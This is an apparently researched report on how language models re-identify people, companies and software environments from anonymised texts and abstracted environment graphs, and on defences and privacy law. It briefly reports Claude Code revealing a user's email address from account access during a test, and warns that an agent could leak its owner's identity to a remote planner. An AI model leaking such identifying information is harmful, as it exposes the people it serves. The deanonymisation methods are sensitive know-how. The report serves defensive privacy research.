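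A model could identify a text's author from memory if it had seen the text with the author's name in training. Memorization can't explain the ICML results, because neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities were ever public. The same is true of nearly all the private reviews, although the text of 19 of them is online without a name.

The other texts appeared online after September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, so that model cannot have been trained on them. It still named the user behind 17% of the Reddit comments and a co-author of 35% of the papers. It is slightly less certain that Fable 5.2 wasn't trained on the texts, because it came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting them. Its stated training cutoff is June 2026, but such dates usually don't cover the later stages of training.

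Some texts also contained direct clues. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews had such a citation, so self-citation explains only a small part of the result.

Desai and colleagues found another leak in an early trial. When Claude Code was asked who wrote a text that its user had written, it quoted the user's email address, which it could access through their account. The researchers switched to the API to prevent this. An agent could reveal its owner to a remote planner in the same way, no matter how abstract the graph is.

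### Familiarity and reasoning

The researchers gave a model only a writer's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3.

Opus 5.5's ratings of how well it knew each writer predicted well whether it could identify them. It correctly named the writer of 92% of stories and 78% of journal reviews by people it said it knew well, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know at all. When a Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified is compared with one it did not, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and has posted more 78% of the time.

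People can use the rating to check how exposed they are, but an attacker can't use it to find an unknown writer, because the model needs the name first.

More reasoning helped most on Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar. Its accuracy on these rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, although the group had only about 19 accounts. Accuracy on very familiar accounts was close to 90% at every setting, and accuracy on unfamiliar ones was zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. The main results used a setting below the highest, so they probably understate what the model can do.

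### Taking the style away

These results are hard to apply to a graph with fixed labels, which has no punctuation, spelling or sentence structure. In one case, Fable 5.2 recognised a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* from the combination of the reviewer's description of their own research field, their specialist position on whether economic growth makes people happier, and their British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. Graph labels could express something like the first clue and perhaps a rough version of the second, but not the third.

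Rewriting gives some idea of how much depends on style. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content, then tested Opus 5.5 on both versions:

| Kind of text | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41% | 16% |
| New Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| New stories | 20% | 16% |
| New papers | 35% | 31% |

Rewriting made the private reviews much less identifiable but the papers only slightly less so, presumably because a paper's subject and argument point to a small group of researchers. It also did little to hide writers the model knew well. Of 34 stories by very familiar writers, Opus 5.5 attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and 27 or 28 afterwards.

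A second experiment removed nearly all the text from 34 new papers that the detector labelled as written by people. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords describing a paper's topic or its title and abstract, and asked it to name two people who work on that problem. It named a co-author of four papers (12%) with the keywords and 18 (53%) with the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model named a co-author of 26 (76%).

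In this study, the five keywords most closely resemble a node with a few content tags. PlanTwin's tags are much less specific than a research topic, but a graph of 300 files would have many more tags.

A paper's topic was almost useless for identifying its reviewer. Given only the paper's title and abstract, Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time, compared with 28% from the review itself. A topic can point to the few people who do a certain kind of research, but many people could have reviewed the paper.

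### Interviews in someone else's words

Wen and Li's artificial interviews also help measure how well models identify people from facts rather than writing style. A language model wrote the interviews, so they contained little or nothing of how the real people write. Three 2026 models with public weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) still named between 15% and 28% of the people without searching. GPT-4.1 Mini, from 2025, named 2.8%.

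Models that could search often guessed the right person before the search results named them. In 184 of the 822 interviews, Kimi K3 searched for the right name before it had read any result containing it. When Wen and Li reran those interviews without search, it still named 81% of the people. So some of the success of search-based attacks comes from knowledge the model already had.

Without search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash gave far fewer high-confidence answers, but more than 93% of them were right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident, and only 55% of the names it gave with very high confidence were right.

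The models' training data may have included more about these people than about most, since all of them had put information about themselves online. The interviews also kept some names; the researchers could leave in a company's name, for example, if the speaker was an employee and not its founder. The result shows that a model can identify someone from facts alone, though these facts were fairly specific.

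### Defendants in Swiss courts

Models did very badly in an older test on anonymised court rulings. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested several models on 7,673 rulings from 2019 by Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The researchers worked with the court, which alone could confirm who the people in the rulings were. Only two small models, both trained on Swiss legal texts, named anyone correctly, and they named the same one person.

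GPT-4, then the strongest model, was tested only on the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most plausible guesses. It replied each time that the person was not in the text, which may have been a refusal.

The researchers had also linked seven rulings to defendants by hand, using newspaper articles. No model could name the defendant in any of the seven unaided. When the researchers gave GPT-4 relevant passages from the articles, it got at least part of the name right for five. The rulings therefore contained enough facts to identify most of these people, but the models either had not learned the news stories or could not recall them.

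GPT-4 did much better on 10,000 Wikipedia biographies with the names removed than on the rulings. In 71% of cases, at least one of its five guesses matched some part of the person's name. This measure is generous, because it would count "Max Orwell" as a match for George Orwell, but the difference is large and fits what Desai and colleagues later found about familiarity. People with Wikipedia biographies appear in many places in a model's training data, while most defendants appear in a few local news stories or none.

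*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cites the Swiss study as evidence that the risk for well-anonymised rulings is low. That was a fair conclusion about the models of 2023, but nobody seems to have repeated the test with current ones. Charpentier and Lison's later work on European rulings doesn't show what a model can do from training alone, because they supplied theirs with background documents.

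### Companies on the telephone

Researchers testing whether a language model can predict share prices worry that it may rely on outcomes it learned in training. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), Glasserman and Lin proposed removing company names and other identifying details from the news before showing it to the model.

Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, tested such masking on transcripts of 327 earnings calls, in which executives discuss their company's results with analysts. They masked the names of companies and people and the stock market codes, then asked a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, released in 2026, which company was speaking. It gave the exact stock market code for 66% of the calls.

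This is a high rate for a fairly small model, and a leading model would probably do better. But the transcripts came from public collections and covered the years before the model's release, so the model may have seen some of them in training with the names still in place. Efe and colleagues had no unpublished calls for comparison, whereas the ICML study had unpublished reviews. Executives also discuss their products, markets and results on these calls, and those details can identify a large company almost as well as its name.

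Models tend to know more about bigger companies. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) tested four older models, including GPT-4o, on companies' revenues. Each tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.5 to 3.6. A small private firm would probably be much harder to recognise than the listed companies in these studies, even from an equally detailed transcript.

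### Databases and other structures

A database schema is closer to an environment graph than any of these texts. It lists a database's tables, their columns and the links between them, but not the data. *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?* (2026) hid parts of schemas and had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, fill them in. The hidden parts could be table names, ordinary columns, data types, constraints (such as which columns identify a row) or links between tables.

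The model did best on constraints it could work out from the rest of the schema. It also restored columns and links better when the visible structure gave clues to them, but table names remained difficult. In another version, a model first described the schema in words and GPT-4o-mini rebuilt it from the description. GPT-4o-mini recovered less of every kind of detail this way, so turning a structure into a description can remove information an attacker would need.

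Rodis (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Towards automated data analysis* that models can infer what columns mean even when the names are obscure. But Rodis's trial gave Gemini 3.0 Pro a full written description of the dataset, so it did not test that claim.

Abedini and colleagues devised a more direct test for MaskSQL. A model is given the masked question and the masked schema and tries to recover the hidden words. The privacy score is the share it fails to recover. Even a low score would not mean that the model had identified the database's owner. Working out that T1 means "Patients" reveals the sector but not the hospital, since thousands of hospitals have a table of patients.

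There seems to be no published test in which a model has to name a software project, a company's computer system or a building from its structure alone. Two invented examples can illustrate what information a model would need to do this.

### A private copy of a well-known project

Suppose a company runs its own copy of a popular open-source shop system. Of the copy's 300 files, 280 come from the public version and 20 are the company's own. A program like PlanTwin sends a remote model a graph of all 300 files.

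The graph probably contains enough information to pick out the public project. If there are 1,000 equally likely projects, ten independent clues, each twice as likely for the right project as for the others, would raise its probability from one in 1,000 to about 50%. A payment module wouldn't be such a clue, because nearly every shop system has one, but an unusual set of dependencies between the tax, stock and discount modules might be.

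It is less clear that a model could use these clues. It has read the project's code and documentation, which are full of distinctive names, but to recognise the graph it would have to work out from memory roughly how many settings files the project has and which modules depend on which. The successful identifications described above all started from words, most of them far more specific than PlanTwin's labels.

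There are some reasons to expect a leading model to succeed at least sometimes. Training data probably includes a great deal about popular software. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 79% of the comments in a forum about C++, but 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may favour programming forums when they choose training data. Extra reasoning also helped models recall people they had learned little about, and it might help them recall the layout of a project.

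An attacker who recognised the project could match most of the 280 public files to the published code, even those with identical labels, because the attacker would know how the files fit together. In the anonymity bound, η could be very large. The 20 remaining files would then stand out, and they reveal the most about the company. One might be a connection to an unusual kind of payment provider, for example, or a report for a particular regulator.

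The attacker would still not know whose copy it was. If 2,000 companies use the project, a guess has a one in 2,000 chance of being right unless the extra files contain clues to the owner. Similarly, in the reviewer test, Opus 5.5 identified the right reviewer from the paper only 2% of the time.

### A system nobody has published

Suppose the graph comes from an insurance company's in-house claims system, and the company has never published the code or described it in public. A model could not recall this system, however long it reasoned, because the system was not in its training data.

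The model could still infer what kind of business a graph comes from. For example, a graph might have three features that are each four times as common in insurers' systems as in others. If 5% of the graphs the model might receive come from insurers and the features are independent, the odds that this one does rise by a factor of 64, and the probability goes from 5% to 77%. If two of the features nearly always occur together, they count as one clue, and the probability rises only to 46%.

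A model could use the same reasoning to identify some of the software in use, since certain combinations of settings files and modules are typical of particular frameworks. The schema study gives this some support, because even a small model could restore missing parts of a structure from the visible parts.

Naming the insurer is much harder. If there are 5,000 insurers and nothing favours one over another, the model has a one in 5,000 chance. Suppose an engineer once gave a talk about the system, and the model learned enough from it to make the graph 1,000 times as likely for that company as for any other insurer. Its chance of naming the company would still be only about 17%.

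A model's familiarity with the company's name would be a poor guide to this risk. A model that has learned a lot about a novelist has usually been trained on a lot of the novelist's prose, which is why the ratings worked for writers. It could learn just as much about a famous insurer from news stories and annual reports without learning anything about how the insurer's claims system is built.

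## Defences and release rules tested against language-model attackers

Language models can identify people from details that remain after names are removed, so researchers have tried changing more of the text. The attackers in their tests range from someone who can only search for an exact phrase to an agent with web access.

### Rewriting rare phrases

Suppose a court masks the names in a judgment but leaves in the words "fell from a grain silo". If only one judgment in the court's archive contains that phrase, anyone who can search the archive can use it to find the original, which includes the names. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (Lison and Anderson, 2025) describes a method meant to prevent this by rewriting every phrase that occurs in fewer than k of the original documents.

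One program indexes which original judgments contain each phrase of up to eight words. It looks up the phrases in the masked document and gives the rare ones to a small language model, which rewords them or replaces them with placeholders. The program repeats this on the new text until no rare phrases are left. It can also check combinations of two or three phrases, since three phrases that each occur in a hundred judgments may occur together in only one.

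Lison and Anderson tested this with k = 2 on 252 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, drawn from a collection of 13,759. About 60% of the phrases that led to a single original survived when the model paraphrased the judgments without a list of rare phrases, compared with 0.1% when it had the list. Rewriting only single phrases still left 43% of the links that relied on combinations of phrases. Checking combinations as well reduced this to 0.2% but required more edits. Another method, based on differential privacy, also removed nearly all the links, but its output was hardly readable and had little to do with the original.

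The attacker in this test could only search for exact words. Lison and Anderson also compared whole documents by meaning, and the right original still came first in the vast majority of cases. They found that preventing this would require deleting about half the words in a judgment. They consider such attacks less urgent because the attacker needs the full originals. This reasoning is sound for hospital notes, but the Court's judgments are public, and a language model may well have been trained on them.

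### Thirteen detectors

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, concentrated on finding every name. They ran thirteen detectors, from simple pattern rules to language models, and replaced anything that at least one of them flagged. In 400 German hospital discharge letters, this method missed one of 2,800 mentions of people and altered 13% of the words that were not identifiers. In a collection of Enron emails, it missed about 1% of the mentions of people and altered 38% of the other words.

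The researchers replaced each name with either a placeholder such as "PERSON" or a made-up name that stayed the same throughout the collection, then tried to undo the replacement. One attack compared how often each made-up name occurred with how common real names are, and it identified nobody. Another compared the words that usually surround a person's name. In the emails, it picked the right person out of 3,697 candidates 72% of the time before the replacement and 0.9% of the time afterwards, or 3.9% if the attacker could train on examples.

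In the third attack, a language model without web access saw one replaced name and had to pick the real one from a list of ten. A random guess would be right 10% of the time:

| Text | Made-up names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 11.0% | 34.0% |
| News and other genres | 29.0% | 63.0% |
| German discharge letters | 8.5% | 12.0% |

The judgments and news texts are public, so the model had probably learned some of them in training, while access to the discharge letters is restricted. Maier and colleagues think this difference explains the pattern. Made-up names seem safer than placeholders only because they mislead the model. An attacker could replace every made-up name with "PERSON" and get exactly the placeholder version, so the higher figures for that version are the better guide to the risk.

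In a newsletter about the study, Maier (2026) concludes that with enough detectors, "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe". The evidence for this is strong for patients' names but much weaker for the rest of the letter. The attack based on surrounding words found the right patient only 2.7% of the time even in the unmodified letters, because most patients appeared in just one letter and the letters all use similar language. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero result after replacement reflects the nature of these letters more than the strength of the protection.

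They also left all dates unchanged, so an attacker could try matching the letters to newspaper stories, as Sweeney did with the Washington hospital records.

### Interviews after further editing

Wen and Li tested defences against a stronger kind of attacker. From their 822 artificial interviews, they took 143 that at least one of twelve attackers had identified. Eleven of the twelve could search the web. With the direct identifiers already gone, the researchers edited the interviews further in five ways:

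| Further edit | Characters changed | Identified by the average attacker | Identified by the best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask remaining names of places, organisations and so on | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Mask them and paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrase the most revealing passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Delete the most revealing passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
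| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Wen and Li trained a small model to find the revealing passages, using records of earlier attacks, including the searches that had led to the right person. This worked better than looking for names, because ordinary phrases often identify someone, such as a job description next to a project and a period of years.

False details reduced the average success rate the most but also made the interviews less accurate. Some attackers noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. At least one attacker still succeeded on 99 of the 143 interviews. Wen and Li did not measure how useful the edited interviews would be to a researcher, so it is hard to say whether any of these edits is worth making.

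### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Maier and colleagues mainly tested whether names remained in the text and whether an attacker could restore the missing ones. Wen and Li tested whether an attacker could identify the person from everything else in the text, which could be possible even for a discharge letter that passed the first test.

The texts also differ, because Wen and Li's interviews drew on web pages that a search could find again, while most patients' illnesses are not described online. Wen and Li's sample also included only interviews that at least one attacker had identified.

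Giving the discharge letters to an agent with web access would help, but nobody could easily check its answers because the hospital removed the real names before Maier and colleagues received the letters. The researchers inserted artificial names for the test.

### A shortlist with a chosen error rate

An organisation could attack each document before release and hold back those that are too easy to trace, instead of editing every document in the same way. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives a shortlist of possible people for each document. The shortlist contains the right person with a probability the organisation chooses in advance.

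Suppose a hospital has nine patient summaries for testing and wants shortlists that include the true patient 80% of the time. An attack program reads each summary and assigns a probability to every candidate. The hospital then scores each summary by adding the probabilities from the top-ranked candidate down to and including the true patient. If the program ranks a wrong patient first at 60% and the true patient second at 18%, the score is 78%.

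Say the nine scores, in order, are 35%, 42%, 50%, 55%, 61%, 70%, 78%, 88% and 97%. The hospital multiplies one more than the number of summaries by the chosen probability, and rounds up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the eighth score, 88%, becomes the cutoff. The program then reads a new summary:

| Candidate | Probability | Running total | On the shortlist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Okafor | 50% | 50% | Yes |
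| Peter Lund | 25% | 75% | Yes |
| Ruth Adler | 10% | 85% | Yes |
| Joan Pryce | 8% | 93% | No |
| Helen Voss | 7% | 100% | No |

If the new summary is of the same kind as the other nine, its true patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. In eight of those ranks, the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the shortlist includes the true patient 80% of the time. This works even if the program's probabilities are badly wrong, though a poor program will produce long shortlists.

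Huang and colleagues applied the method to 1,268 European court judgments. They gave the attacker different information about the cases and asked for 95% shortlists. The typical (median) lengths were:

| What the attacker knows about each case | Lighter masking | Quasi-identifiers masked too |
|---|---|---|
| Basic metadata | 1,268 | 1,268 |
| Keywords | 1 | 4 |
| Text of the case | 1 | 1 |

One attacker can therefore easily trace a judgment that another cannot trace at all. Heavier masking helped somewhat against an attacker who had keywords, but not against one who had the text.

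Huang and colleagues suggest withholding documents whose shortlists have fewer than k names. This rule could let through some risky documents, because the top name on a long shortlist may still be a good guess. In a test with 1,000 candidate biographies, the typical shortlist had 264 names, yet the attacker's first guess was right 36% of the time. A long shortlist shows only that many names are needed to be 95% sure of including the right person. The 95% is also an average over all documents, so unusual people may have less protection.

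The guarantee covers only the attacker that the organisation tested. When Huang and colleagues calibrated the method for an attacker with ten blog posts by each author and then tried an attacker with a single post, the shortlists contained the right author 83.5% of the time instead of 95%. They advise recalibrating for every new model, prompt or snapshot of the web. They used language models only to extract clues for a matching program. In some tests the clues made no difference, and on the judgments they made the attack worse. A leading model with web access might produce much shorter lists.

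### Whom the law treats as an attacker

Privacy laws also depend on assumptions about what an attacker knows. The US health privacy rule, issued under HIPAA, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records. One is Safe Harbor, which requires the hospital to remove the identifiers on the list described earlier and to have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. According to HHS, knowing about published re-identification methods does not by itself count as actual knowledge.

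The wide availability of language models makes almost no difference under Safe Harbor. A hospital can know that models can identify people from anonymous text and still comply. Its position might change if it tested a model on its own records and the model identified a patient. Unfortunately, this gives hospitals a reason not to run the test.

The other way is expert determination, which requires an expert to conclude that the risk is very small that an expected recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. A model that anyone can use for a few dollars should count as reasonably available, along with any information it has memorized or can look up. But the rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small", so two experts could reach different conclusions from the same test results.

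Under the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the organisation that holds the data or by someone else. The preamble lists cost, time, available technology and technological developments as factors. A cheap, widely available model fits this test well, at least where it has a realistic chance of success. Such a model probably would not make every old dataset personal data, since the attacks on Google's search data named fewer than one target in a thousand.

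In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU Court of Justice considered whether the same data can be personal for one holder but not for another. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent them to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the Board could connect the codes to people. The Court held that such comments are not necessarily personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying who wrote them. The Board could identify the writers, so it should have told them that Deloitte might receive their comments.

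The case concerned the privacy law for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* explains that draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, also focus on the recipient. If the recipient runs a leading language model, a regulator would presumably have to consider what that model can recall or find. Recipients could also differ less in their ability to identify people, since a small consultancy can now use much the same models as a large technology company.

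Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million in September 2026. IQVIA had claimed that its database on about a million patients of 800 family doctors was anonymous. According to the EDPB's official summary, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, each patient had a permanent code that linked their records over the years. Combined with the patient's year of birth, sex, location, diagnoses and prescriptions, this code made it possible to single people out and potentially identify them by reasonably available means. The database also contained direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients.

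IQVIA had relied partly on a risk assessment based on k-anonymity. According to *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026), the Garante objected that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes, and held that the ability to re-identify people is enough to make data non-anonymous, even if the company never intends to do so. IQVIA could not benefit from the *SRB* ruling as a mere recipient, because it had designed the whole data flow. The company has reserved the right to appeal. If the reasoning stands, a capable model could affect whether data are anonymous even before anyone uses the model on the data.

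These laws would not apply to most environment graphs, because they protect people, not companies. But a graph of a freelancer's files or a doctor's patient folders could be personal data.

### Designing and testing an environment graph

Nobody seems to have tested any of these defences on an environment graph. The simplest change would be to use broader classes. In PlanTwin's matching test, knowing a file's class as well as its kind helped the attacker a great deal. A planner seldom needs the exact class of every file, so the local program could label most files as code and give a narrower class only when a task requires it.

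It would also help to use fewer tags, as Yu and colleagues recommend. A study of chest X-rays gives some idea of how much each extra detail can help an attacker. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, considered a hospital that releases X-rays without their written reports. The attacker has the reports from another source, without knowing which X-ray each belongs to, and uses a model that can compare images with text. The table shows how many of the attacker's 100 most confident matches were right:

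| What the attacker uses | Candidate reports | Right matches |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 24,587 | 2% |
| Sex, age band and direction of the X-ray | 24,587 | 25% |
| The model and those three attributes | 24,587 | 68% |
| The same, plus the year | 24,587 | 99% |
| The model and the three attributes, without the year | 123,100 | 37% |

Adding one more coarse attribute made nearly every confident match correct, while enlarging the collection fivefold made most of them wrong. A company can't easily increase the number of projects that resemble its own, but the supplier of a program like PlanTwin could adapt Lison and Anderson's index to count how many customers' environments share each combination of tags and edges. The supplier could then broaden the labels in any combination that fewer than k environments share. It would need to see many customers' graphs, which would also require protection.

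False labels look less promising because they would mislead the planner as well as the attacker, and the interview test suggests that a strong model may detect that they are false.

Before sending a graph to a remote planner, the company could ask a model to identify the environment's owner, list the software it contains and rate its confidence in each answer. The model should be at least as capable as the planner, and the company should test it with and without web search. The company could run a model with public weights on its own machines to avoid giving the graph to an outsider during the test, though web searches could still reveal parts of it. It could then remove one tag or group of edges at a time to see which ones the model relied on.

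A supplier could do the same with many environments whose owners it knows, and should include some owners the model is unlikely to have heard of. It should look separately at the model's most confident answers, because these can be right much more often than the average. In the X-ray study, the attack with three attributes was right for 6% of all images, but for 68% of the 100 most confident matches. Even if the model names none of 50 owners, the true identification rate could still be about 6%, so a small test can't rule out much. The supplier would also need to repeat the test when stronger models come out.
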